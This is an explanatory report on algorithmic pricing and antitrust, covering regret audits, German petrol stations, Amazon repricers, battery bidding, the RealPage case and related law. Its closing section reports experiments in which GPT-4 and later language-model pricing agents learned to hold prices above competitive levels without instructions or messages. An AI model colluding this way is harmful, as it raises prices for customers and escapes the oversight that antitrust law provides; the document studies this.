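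The second seller can do much better with other probabilities. Suppose it charges 1 with probability 1/e, about 37 per cent, and otherwise draws a price between 1/e and 1, with lower prices more likely, so that its price is above any given p in that range with probability 1/(ep). The learner then earns p × 1/(ep) = 1/e whichever price in the range it charges. A tiny adjustment to the probabilities makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then sells only when the second seller charges 1, and the second seller sells the rest of the time. Each earns about 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74 on average.

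Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found prices of this size by computer for up to 200 possible prices. They also proved a more general result with a weaker numerical bound. If one seller uses any no-regret learner and the other does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, average prices stay at a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however small the gaps between possible prices. Both sellers share in the extra profit.

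Neither seller has much reason to change its algorithm. The learner is already making its best reply to a rival that never reacts. If the learner's algorithm also has no swap regret, the second seller can find a fixed strategy that earns almost as much as any algorithm could, including one that makes threats. The two algorithms therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium. This contradicts the view of Calvano and colleagues, and of many other economists, that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimise.

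The model favours high prices in one way, by assuming that customers always buy from one of the two sellers. A real seller would lose some customers altogether at prices near the monopoly level. The sellers also see each other's pricing probabilities, not just the prices.

### Auditing sellers for regret

Hartline and colleagues proposed that regulators test each seller's data for swap regret. A seller would log its prices, its sales and the probability with which its algorithm chose each price. The regulator would use these records to estimate what other prices would have earned, and a seller whose swap regret stayed high would fail the test. The regulator would not need to read any code, and a seller could always pass by pricing well, whatever its rivals did.

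The original test required the algorithm to give every price some chance in every period, so that the data would show how customers responded to each one. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) dropped this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. If a seller has never tried a price, the new test assumes the highest regret that the data allow. They also found that a test for external regret alone would be too weak, because one seller could steer a learning rival into high prices for a large share of the time while the external regret of both shrank towards zero.

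In the result without threats, only the learner would pass the stricter audit, because it has almost no swap regret. The second seller would fail because the audit holds the learner's prices fixed. Against those prices, which were just under 1, the second seller could have earned nearly 1 per period instead of 0.37 by undercutting every time. If it had actually done so, the learner would have lowered its prices in response and the profit would have disappeared. The audit would therefore fail a seller that makes no threats and has no more profitable algorithm to switch to.

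In these models, auditing every seller would still keep prices competitive, but auditing only some might not. If a no-swap-regret algorithm competes with a person, or with a simple program that the rules don't cover, prices can stay high even though the audited seller passes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline favours banning all pricing algorithms except those with no swap regret, but acknowledges that this would not prevent every bad outcome when they compete with humans. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, has no remedy and is reluctant to treat regret as an offence. He told Quanta Magazine that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," and that this has not historically been illegal.

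Sellers could also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs. The regulator may know only a range for a seller's cost, and the seller passes if any cost in that range would make its regret low. Hartline and colleagues tried the audit on Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The audit caught them when the range was narrow and close to the true cost, but passed them when the range extended far above the true cost. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers that charge 1.78 with a true cost of 1 have the same prices and sales as two honest competitors with a cost of about 1.35. To catch the first pair, a regulator would need enough evidence about their costs to rule out 1.35.

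## Pricing software at German petrol stations and in online retail

The Q-learning programs were tested in a simple market, with as much time as they needed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how competition changed when many real firms adopted pricing software. It examined German petrol stations, whose prices are unusually easy to follow. Since August 2013, every station has had to report each price change in real time to a government office, which passes the prices on to apps and websites. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but pricing software can use the same data. Economists can also subtract the wholesale price from the pump price to get a station's *margin*.

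According to trade publications, pricing software that learns from data became widely available in Germany in 2017. In a summary of the study, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its four researchers, note that developers disclose little about their algorithms, except that the software trains on past prices, sales and costs and keeps updating as new results arrive.

### Working out which stations used software

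No public record shows which stations bought the software. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's behaviour: how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each aspect, they found the week of the clearest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within a month of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

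Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because a good manager might both buy the software and raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore needed an *instrument*, something that affected adoption but did not depend on the individual station. They used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise it for all of them.

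Suppose 60 per cent of one brand's stations adopt pricing software and 10 per cent of another's do, and the first brand's average margin rises by 0.6 cents a litre more than the second's. If the brands differ in no other way, the gap of 50 percentage points in adoption accounts for the whole 0.6 cents, so adoption raises a station's margin by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 cents a litre. The real calculation also allows for differences between stations and over time.

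### Margins rose only where every station adopted

By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but the effect depended on the local market:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| **One station, which adopts** | No significant rise |
| **Two or three stations, only some adopt** | No significant rise |
| **Two or three stations, all adopt** | Almost 40 per cent |

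The last figure comes from Clark and Ershov's summary. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30 per cent in its announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov, so the exact size is uncertain. Clark and Ershov say the increase is similar to what earlier studies found when petrol stations coordinated their prices. In the January 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, which estimated 38 per cent for markets with two stations, pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre. That adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

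In the same draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. The researchers took the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. But a year is too short for the kind of learning Calvano and colleagues simulated, which would take about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Either the German software learned much faster, perhaps by training on past data, or the delay had another cause. The draft's data also ended in December 2018, leaving only about six months to observe the higher margins.

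The study's most important result is the contrast between one station adopting the software and two rivals both adopting it, because it suggests that the software changed how the stations competed with each other. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have helped a station with no local rival, or one whose rival still set prices by hand, but neither raised its margin significantly.

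The stations' responses to each other fit this explanation. Where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This would make undercutting unprofitable, as punishment did in the simulations. Part of the result follows from the method, because a faster response to rivals was one of the four signs used to identify adoption. But that sign did not distinguish price cuts from increases, so it does not explain why only responses to cuts became more likely.

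The stations may also have bought the same software. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose product many German stations adopted. A supplier that serves both stations in a town could use data from each to advise the other, or design its product to suit both. In *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, Harrington (2020) modelled software designed by an outside supplier and found that it weakens competition even if only one firm adopts it, and weakens it more as others follow. Keppo and colleagues suggest that programs may coordinate only if they are similar enough to interpret each other's price changes. Clark and Ershov could not observe which software each station used, and recommend that competition authorities carry out a census.

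### Doubts about the adopters

The German study's results depend on correctly identifying which stations adopted pricing software. A station can change its behaviour in two ways within a month for other reasons, such as a new manager. The number of stations counted as adopters also depends on the definition used. The 2021 draft, which used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters.

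Such random errors would probably make the estimated effects too small. For example, recording a market where both stations had adopted as having one adopter would make the two kinds of market look more alike than they were. A more serious error would arise if brands had changed their pricing in some other way at the same time. Shell introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. If another brand had done something similar in the summer of 2017, its stations would have responded faster to rivals and might have earned higher margins without any learning software. Using brand adoption as the instrument would not remove this error, because the change would affect the whole brand. As a check, the researchers replaced brand adoption with the quality of local broadband, which cloud-based software needs. The estimated effects were similar but somewhat larger.

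The 2021 draft also treated each postcode as a market. A station alone in its postcode may still have a rival across the road in the next one, which makes the comparison with monopolies less reliable.

A station that has bought the software may not let it set prices, although developers say most customers leave it to run alone. In the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm that colluded with copies of itself. Prices were higher at first among participants who had to hand over control completely, but fell in later games. Participants who could override the algorithm often did so, and others undercut its prices, which discouraged further adoption. A petrol company has more reason than a laboratory volunteer to leave the software's prices alone, but the experiment suggests that firms may not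 end up colluding just because they buy software that can.

Germany has since limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, according to *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026). A station that cuts its price in the afternoon, whether to win customers or to punish a rival, cannot raise it again until noon the next day.

### A faster seller can raise prices without colluding

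Software can also weaken competition when only one seller has a fast program. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers change prices much more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. The slowest retailers changed prices about once a week and the fastest several times an hour. An earlier version of the paper describes the data as hourly prices from five major retailers, and the online appendix lists seven brands of allergy medicine, including Claritin and Zyrtec.

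Suppose North and South face the same demand as the two shops in the earlier example of mild agents, where each chose a markup of 11 over cost and earned 242 if both simply maximised profit. North now reprices every few minutes and South only once a day. Whatever South charges, North moves almost at once to its own most profitable markup. South knows that if it cuts its price, North will cut too, so the cut will win few customers. South does best with a markup of about 11.8, and North follows with about 11.2. South then earns 243 and North 251.

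Both shops gain at their customers' expense, although North never punishes South and neither gives up current profit to earn more later. A ban on collusion would not prevent this. Brown and MacKay observed how often the retailers changed prices, but they estimated the effect on price levels with a model rather than by measuring prices before and after a retailer became faster.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025) adds commitment, meaning that the faster firm sets a rule and leaves it in place. In the example, North could charge a markup of 15.9 as long as South charges 17.5, and otherwise switch at once to whichever markup earns North the most that day. If South complies, it earns about 243, as much as it could get by disobeying. North earns about 297, more than the 272 each shop would earn in a cartel, and customers are slightly worse off than under the cartel. This works even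 if South is impatient and has no wish to collude. Brown and MacKay found that a fast firm can also push up the prices of a rival that adjusts by trial and error and sees only its own profit. Whenever that rival tries a lower price, the fast firm lowers its price too, so the rival learns that lower prices attract few customers.

Firms can buy the speed that this strategy requires. MacKay and Brown told Britain's competition authority that one supplier charges $249 a month for software that reacts in 90 seconds, and $79 for hourly price changes. Two customers of the same supplier can therefore change prices at different speeds.

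*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies a real petrol market in which one retailer lost access to fast, detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust case was settled. Competition weakened and margins rose. Without the data, the retailer could not quickly match price cuts. This committed it to the prices it had set, so its rivals could safely charge more. The settlement was supposed to benefit drivers, but it probably left them worse off.

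### Amazon sellers that raise prices and wait

Third-party sellers on Amazon use simple repricing programs, which at first made competition fiercer. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that sellers who started using these programs cut their prices by 16.93 per cent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 per cent.

The companies that make the tools then turned to *resetting* to end these price wars. The program regularly raises its price to try to get rivals to follow. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other from $20 down to $12. Overnight, one seller's program raises its price back to $20. If the other seller always charges one cent less than its cheapest rival, it moves to $19.99, and the two start undercutting each other again from there. The second seller can help raise prices without knowing it.

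Where a product had fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4 per cent. With more sellers, at least one is probably more likely to keep its price low. The estimates of this increase and of the earlier fall concern different events and may concern different products, so the two do not simply cancel out.

The price patterns resemble the Edgeworth cycles of the IBM simulations, but Musolff found that the data better fit a model in which sellers choose a program and let it set prices. In that model, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. Such cycles were still rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. Musolff warns that they could become much more common if the available tools stay the same.

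Programs that coordinate do not always harm customers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, used simulations and Amazon data to study sellers that choose both prices and advertising bids. They found that learning programs can settle on prices below the competitive level when customers find it hard to search. Sellers lower their costs by bidding less against each other for advertising, and some of the saving reaches customers.

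### Batteries that hold back power

Unlike the German researchers, Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, could observe which supplier's software each firm used. The firms own large batteries that sell power into Australia's electricity grid. Software submits their bids every five minutes, and two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known.

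Batteries with the same software raised and lowered their bids together. This alone does not prove that they avoided competing, since similar programs should respond similarly to the same shortage. After a reform in July 2025 made more data public on how much energy the batteries held, the bids of batteries with the same software moved even more closely together, but the batteries also became better at saving power for hours when it was scarce.

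Eschenbaum therefore tested whether the software gave up one battery's profit to protect the profit of others. Suppose a battery could earn $200 more by selling power it is holding back, but the sale would lower the market price and cost other owners' batteries on the same software $300. An owner that cares only about its own profit would sell. If the software weights the other batteries' profit by λ, the sale is worth 200 − 300λ, so the software holds the power back when λ is above 2/3. Eschenbaum estimated the value of each battery's stored energy, changed individual bids, and recalculated prices using the market's own rules. During the evening peak, λ was close to 1, as if one company owned all the batteries on the software.

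This happened only when a supplier ran more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity bid near the market price. Above about 70 per cent, too few cases involved different owners to test this reliably. Eschenbaum also formed 500 sets of comparable groups from batteries that used different software, and none explained the withheld power as well as the real groups did. The estimated cost to consumers was $5.5 million a year.

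The test's main weakness is that nobody can observe what stored energy is worth to its owner, so a battery with a good reason to wait would look as if it were protecting others. Eschenbaum calculated that these hidden costs would have to be implausibly large to explain the behaviour. The test still does not show why the software behaved this way, and its supplier may not have intended it.

### What market data can separate

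*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice substantial. That is fair, although Musolff's first result points the other way. The evidence that programs collude is weaker, because several explanations predict the same prices. Markets with different numbers of adopters help to separate some of them:

| Explanation | One station, no rival | One of two adopts | Both adopt |
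|---|---|---|---|
| **Better demand estimates** | Margin probably rises | Margin probably rises | Unclear |
| **Speed advantage** | No change | Both margins rise | Advantage disappears |
| **Punishment of price cuts** | No change | Little or no change | Both margins rise |
| **Shared learning errors** | No change | Little or no change | Both margins rise |
| **Supplier that protects joint profit** | No change | No change | Both margins rise |
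| **German estimates** | No significant rise | No significant rise | Margins rise by 30 to 40 per cent |

The German results therefore suggest that better demand estimates were not the main cause of the higher margins. They are also evidence against a large speed advantage, which should have raised margins as soon as one station adopted the software. A small speed advantage could have gone undetected, since the average markup in the North and South example rose by only about 4 per cent when North became faster.

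Price data alone cannot easily separate the three remaining explanations. Records of which supplier each firm uses would help to identify a supplier's influence, as they did for the batteries. Separating punishment from learning errors would require knowing how a program responds to an unexpected price cut. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators run pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it, and look for programs that punish price cuts. This would extend Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut test to commercial software, but den Boer and colleagues' objection would still apply, because a program with no collusive strategy can produce the same fall and recovery in prices.

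## RealPage and the law on shared pricing software

RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. Investigators know far more about RealPage than about the firms that supply software for German petrol stations or Australian batteries, because the US Justice Department obtained its internal documents and took sworn testimony from its customers. Courts and legislators have since had to decide when rivals' use of the same program counts as an agreement on prices.

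### How the software arrived at a rent

The fullest description is the complaint reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It gives only the plaintiffs' account, and RealPage later settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Landlords used two closely related products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, to price about 3 million apartments. Each landlord agreed to supply private data, updated every night: the rents tenants actually signed for, discounts, lease lengths and applications. RealPage also collected data from landlords who used its other programs, which brought the total to more than 16 million apartments. The newer product then worked as follows:

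1. RealPage trained its models on millions of leases from many landlords, to predict how many people would apply for an apartment or renew a lease.
2. For each building, the software picked similar buildings nearby and used their signed leases to calculate a market minimum and maximum rent.
3. Every night it forecast how many apartments the building would let, and recommended a new rent if lettings were off target. If rivals' rents had risen, it recommended an increase even when lettings were on target.
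4. It used rivals' leases again to estimate how many tenants a change in rent would win or lose, and so how large the change should be.
5. Once the building's manager had entered a rent for each type of apartment, the software priced individual apartments and lease lengths. It charged more for leases that would end when many apartments, including rivals' apartments, were likely to be empty.

The software never recommended a rent below the market minimum, but it could recommend one above the market maximum. Suppose similar apartments rent for $1,500 to $1,900. If a landlord would earn most by charging $1,450 in a weak month and $1,950 in a strong one, the software recommends $1,500 and $1,950. The minimum raises the average recommendation from $1,700 to $1,725. It also prevents the software from advising any user to be the first to go below the range.

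Managers could reject a recommendation, but accepting was easier. They could accept many at once, while each rejection needed a written business reason, which went to a RealPage pricing adviser. If the adviser disagreed, the matter went to the manager's superior. RealPage also urged landlords to switch on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. Rivals' data affected even landlords who rejected every recommendation, through the adjustments in the last step.

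### Coordinating rivals who never speak

Landlords often cut the rent without changing the advertised price. An apartment advertised at $1,800 with one month free on a twelve-month lease averages $1,650 a month. A rival without access to the lease may see only the $1,800. In the coffee shops' game, a price cut that went unnoticed for one extra period made collusion harder to sustain. Pooled lease data make it easier to sustain, because the program that prices the rival's apartments receives data on the discount overnight.

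A common supplier can also give all its customers the same rule for responding to the market. According to the complaint, a RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other." RealPage often told clients that a rising tide raises all ships. One landlord praised another RealPage product for using other subscribers' private data to suggest rents, and called this "classic price fixing."

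But RealPage's customers also allegedly communicated directly. According to the trade publication Multifamily Dive, the department alleged that Greystar, one of the largest US landlords, shared its standard auto-accept settings with a competitor, Willow Bridge, when asked. Landlords also allegedly discussed renewal increases and discounts at user groups that RealPage hosted. The case is therefore poor evidence of what shared software does when its users don't communicate with each other.

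### The government's case from 2024 to 2026

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. In January 2025 they added six landlords, and two more states joined. The complaint made three claims:

- RealPage and the landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data.
- They unlawfully agreed to use software that aligned their prices.
- RealPage unlawfully monopolised the market for such software, of which it held about 80 per cent.

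Neither claim about agreements required proof that landlords had met. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge argues that by licensing RealPage's software and using it as designed, while understanding its likely effect, each landlord agreed with RealPage to align prices.

RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gives the precise terms, and the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains them. The main changes to the software are these:

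| | Before, according to the complaint | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals' private data when recommending a rent** | Used in nearly every step | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| **Rivals' private data when training models** | New data used three or four times a year | At least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| **Limits on recommendations** | Hard floor, soft ceiling | Landlords can let rents go as far below the range as above it |
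| **Automatic acceptance** | RealPage urged landlords to use it | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| **Refusing a recommendation** | Written reason, reviewed by an adviser | RealPage may not discourage refusal or reward acceptance |

One exception lets the software use data from another owner's building when a building has less than two years of records, but only if the other building is in a different metropolitan area. Existing models must not distinguish between places smaller than a state, and new ones must not distinguish between any places within the country. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for private data and stop hosting discussions of pricing strategy. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four.

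The 12-month rule is stricter than earlier practice. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that US agencies used to regard data more than three months old as unlikely to cause concern, until they withdrew that guidance in 2023. The longer period suits apartments because most leases last a year, so a rent agreed three months ago is usually still in force.

The settlement still lets RealPage use rivals' public data, including advertised rents and discounts and whatever a landlord tells anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. The software loses access to hidden discounts, but German petrol stations could see only their rivals' public prices, and their margins still rose where all of them adopted pricing software. A group that favours tougher enforcement criticised the deal. The government replied that the deal fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage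 Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge approved the settlement later in May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, settled with the department in July 2026. Its settlement terms look stricter than RealPage's. They bar the company from using an outside product trained on other landlords' private data, agreeing with a competing manager to use a particular product, or pooling data from different owners whose buildings it manages.

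RealPage paid no penalty to the federal government, but renters had sued separately, and in October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some states are still suing. RealPage argues that its federal settlement makes their claims moot, and the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the District of Columbia's own case. Because RealPage and the landlords have settled so many of these cases, judges have had few chances to rule on whether the software was legal.

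### Did the software raise rents?

RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica, the news organisation whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. According to Justia, a legal information site, RealPage has also argued that landlords use its software for less than 10 per cent of US rental units and that a housing shortage is the main cause of high rents.

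The national figure is a poor measure of competition, because someone looking for an apartment in Charlotte will not take one in Seattle. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV. The shortage is a better argument, because rents can rise steeply for reasons unrelated to software. Prosecutors reported that one landlord raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software, but this proves little without a comparison with similar buildings that did not adopt it.

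The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings with and without pricing software in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, using data from 2005 to 2019. Their results partly support RealPage. Buildings with the software raised rents more than others in booms but also cut them more in downturns, as a landlord with better forecasts would. To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated what each building would have charged if it cared only about its own profit. Actual rents were closer to those predicted by a model in which users of the same software took account of one another's profits. They estimated that this added about $25 a month to the rent per apartment.

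In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate of $70 a month per apartment, or $3.8 billion for 2023. That total implies about 4.5 million apartments, for which $25 a month would come to about $1.4 billion. Both estimates come from models of how renters choose between apartments, and neither study could observe what rents would have been without the software. The council also assumed that landlords using the software coordinated, so its figure estimates what coordination would cost and is not evidence that it happened. Coordination probably raised some rents, but the evidence does not establish by how much.

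### Why the law asks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Charging a high price does not violate Section 1, and neither does tacit collusion, because it involves no agreement.

The usual justification is that it is hard to say what a court should prohibit if North's and South's programs merely match each other's prices. A court can order the owners to stop telephoning each other, but an order to ignore South's price would also stop North from matching South's discounts, which is how competition normally works. The law professor Donald Turner argued in 1962 that such an order would require firms to act irrationally. The proposed audits for regret are meant to answer this objection by giving a seller a standard it can meet alone.

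US courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal whatever its effects, but they usually judge an agreement to share information by whether it harms competition. The outcome of such a case can therefore depend on evidence about rents.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also covers *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. The law therefore treats four situations differently, even if customers pay the same price in all of them:

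| Situation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement** | Unlawful, and can be a crime | Unlawful |
| **Rivals use one supplier** | Unlawful if they agreed to fix prices, or to share data in a way that harms competition | Unlawful if they knowingly coordinate through the supplier |
| **Rivals independently adopt similar software** | Lawful | Lawful |
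| **Agents learn to collude without instructions or messages** | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

The case of David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, is an example of the first situation. In 2013 he and some competitors agreed on the prices of certain posters, and he wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement. He pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined another poster seller, Trod, £163,371 in 2016 for a similar arrangement with a rival. Neither case required new law, because people had made the agreement and the software only saved them from changing prices by hand.

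Collusion is harder to judge when rivals share a supplier. Lawyers call a conspiracy organized through a shared supplier *hub-and-spoke*, where the supplier is the hub and its contracts with the competitors are the spokes. To show price-fixing among the competitors, a plaintiff must also show a rim, which is an agreement linking them to one another. Competitors can form such an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each knew the others had received the same proposal. The Supreme Court held that the distributors conspired by going along with the plan, knowing that it required joint action.

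The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for software in *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message that it would cap their online discounts at 3 per cent. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or took similar steps. The presumption did not apply to agencies that were unaware of the message, and sending it was not enough to prove that an agency had read it.

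### The casino hotels

US appeals courts have applied these principles to software that recommends room prices to casino hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of Las Vegas hotels argued that the hotels had raised prices by licensing the same software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim in August 2025. In the opinion, published by FindLaw, the court accepted that hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. But these hotels had bought their licences independently, and the guests did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) summarises the ruling as meaning that competitors do not break Section 1 merely by each choosing to adopt similar pricing tools.

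The American Antitrust Institute, which wants stricter enforcement, objected that the software used the hotels' private data to make recommendations that reduced occupancy and raised prices. It urged the full court to reconsider, but the court refused in December 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics takes the opposing view that automating a lawful business practice does not make it unlawful. That is true, but it applies only if the practice was lawful before it was automated. A human consultant who collected rivals' private prices every night and advised each of them what to charge would also draw antitrust scrutiny.

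In July 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, revived a case brought by guests against Atlantic City hotels that used the same supplier's pricing software. It held that the guests' allegations, if true, could support the conclusion that the hotels had agreed to fix prices through the software. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advises companies that the legal risk is greatest when they share nonpublic information through an algorithm and follow most of its recommendations.

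The Ninth and Third Circuit rulings are better described as a potential conflict, as Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) call them, than as a split between the courts, as Alston & Bird do. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim before the appeal, as Mondaq reports, so the Ninth Circuit considered only whether the licences themselves restrained competition, while the Third Circuit considered whether the hotels had conspired with one another. The Third Circuit also ruled at an early stage, when a court assumes that the allegations are true, and the plaintiffs in that case still have to prove them.

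### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, names shared software directly. It defines a *common pricing algorithm* as any method "used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data" to influence a price or other commercial term. The definition covers public as well as private data. The law prohibits two things:

- using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade
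- using or distributing one while coercing somebody else to adopt the price it recommends

AB 325's first prohibition still depends on an agreement, so it adds little to existing law. The second prohibits coercion even without an agreement, and it could apply to a supplier that punishes customers for rejecting its price recommendations. The law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether requiring a written reason for each refusal counts. AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law. Plaintiffs must still make a conspiracy plausible, but their complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

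New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only housing but goes further. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning it collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses them by computer and recommends rents or other terms. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of such software are treated as having made an unlawful agreement, so a plaintiff need not show that they had any understanding with one another. The law does not exempt public data, and RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech.

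Neither law would do much to stop the Q-learning programs that reached high prices in simulations, because those programs shared only the prices each could see, and no supplier advised both sellers. If two California shops used the same company's language model to read and respond to each other's posted prices, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm. But the shops would still be acting lawfully under AB 325 unless there was also a conspiracy or coercion.

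### Who answers for an agent's conduct

Authorities have consistently said that using software does not excuse firms from antitrust law. In March 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department told a court that hotels cannot use algorithms to evade that law (Jain and Kiran, 2025, *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*). When the Justice Department sued RealPage that August, its deputy attorney general said that "training a machine to break the law is still breaking the law." The department kept this position after a change of government. When it announced the settlement in November 2025, its antitrust chief, Abigail Slater, said that "competing companies must make independent pricing decisions" and that the department would continue to enforce this as AI tools spread.

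The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which still apply, compare software to an employee or consultant under a firm's direction. *Agentic AI*, a 2026 article by Prompers, Ford and colleagues at the law firm Linklaters, quotes the guidelines' conclusion that "an algorithm remains under the firm's control," so the firm is liable even if the algorithm influenced its actions. The article also notes that Britain's CMA has published research on AI agents that stresses how closely competition and consumer law overlap in this area.

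These statements establish who is responsible for an agent's conduct, but not whether the conduct is illegal. If an employee agrees on prices with a rival, the employer is liable for that agreement. If North's program learns by itself that undercutting South is unprofitable, North's owner is responsible for the program, but the program has only done what the owner could lawfully have done in person. The comparison with an employee would matter more if the two programs exchanged messages promising to keep prices high. A court would then have to decide whether programs can make an agreement on behalf of owners who knew nothing about it.

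Prompers and colleagues expect authorities to ask whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its agent's behaviour. They advise firms to monitor their agents, record what the agents do, and require a person's approval for risky actions. These precautions may help a firm show that it acted responsibly, but many authorities, including the Commission and the CMA, will not reduce a fine because of them. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a firm's worldwide turnover.

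## Language models that set prices without talking to each other

Antitrust law probably does not apply to agents that arrive at high prices without being told to and without messaging each other. Q-learning programs took so long to do this that real shops were unlikely to use them, but language models have done it within 300 periods in experiments.

### GPT-4 in the Q-learning market

Fish and colleagues ran the first full study of language models as sellers. They used Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Each seller was a copy of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the main runs took place in December 2023 and January 2024.

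In every period, the agent received a prompt with its goal, its cost, a price ceiling and up to 100 periods of history, including both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. Language models keep no memory between calls, so the prompt also included two notes the agent had written in the previous period, headed plans and insights. The agent explained its reasoning, rewrote its notes and set a price. The prompt didn't describe how demand worked or identify the rival as a program.

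Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both instructed the agent to maximize long-run profit and explore many pricing strategies, and neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation. The first also instructed the agent not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and stated that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

The experiment tested each prompt in 21 runs of 300 periods. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 periods. The second prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 0.55. The first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the first prompt also answered that a lower price sells more, so the prompts probably differed more in emphasis than in information.

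When an agent with the first prompt faced one with the second, it charged more than its rival and earned less. Some of the benefit of its high price went to the other seller. The same pattern appeared in later experiments with mixed models.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, using the first prompt and a high level of reasoning. After two years of progress in language models, the tendency to price above the competitive level remained, with an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 0.43. They also found prices above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and, to varying degrees, with Claude and Gemini models.

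### Fear of a price war

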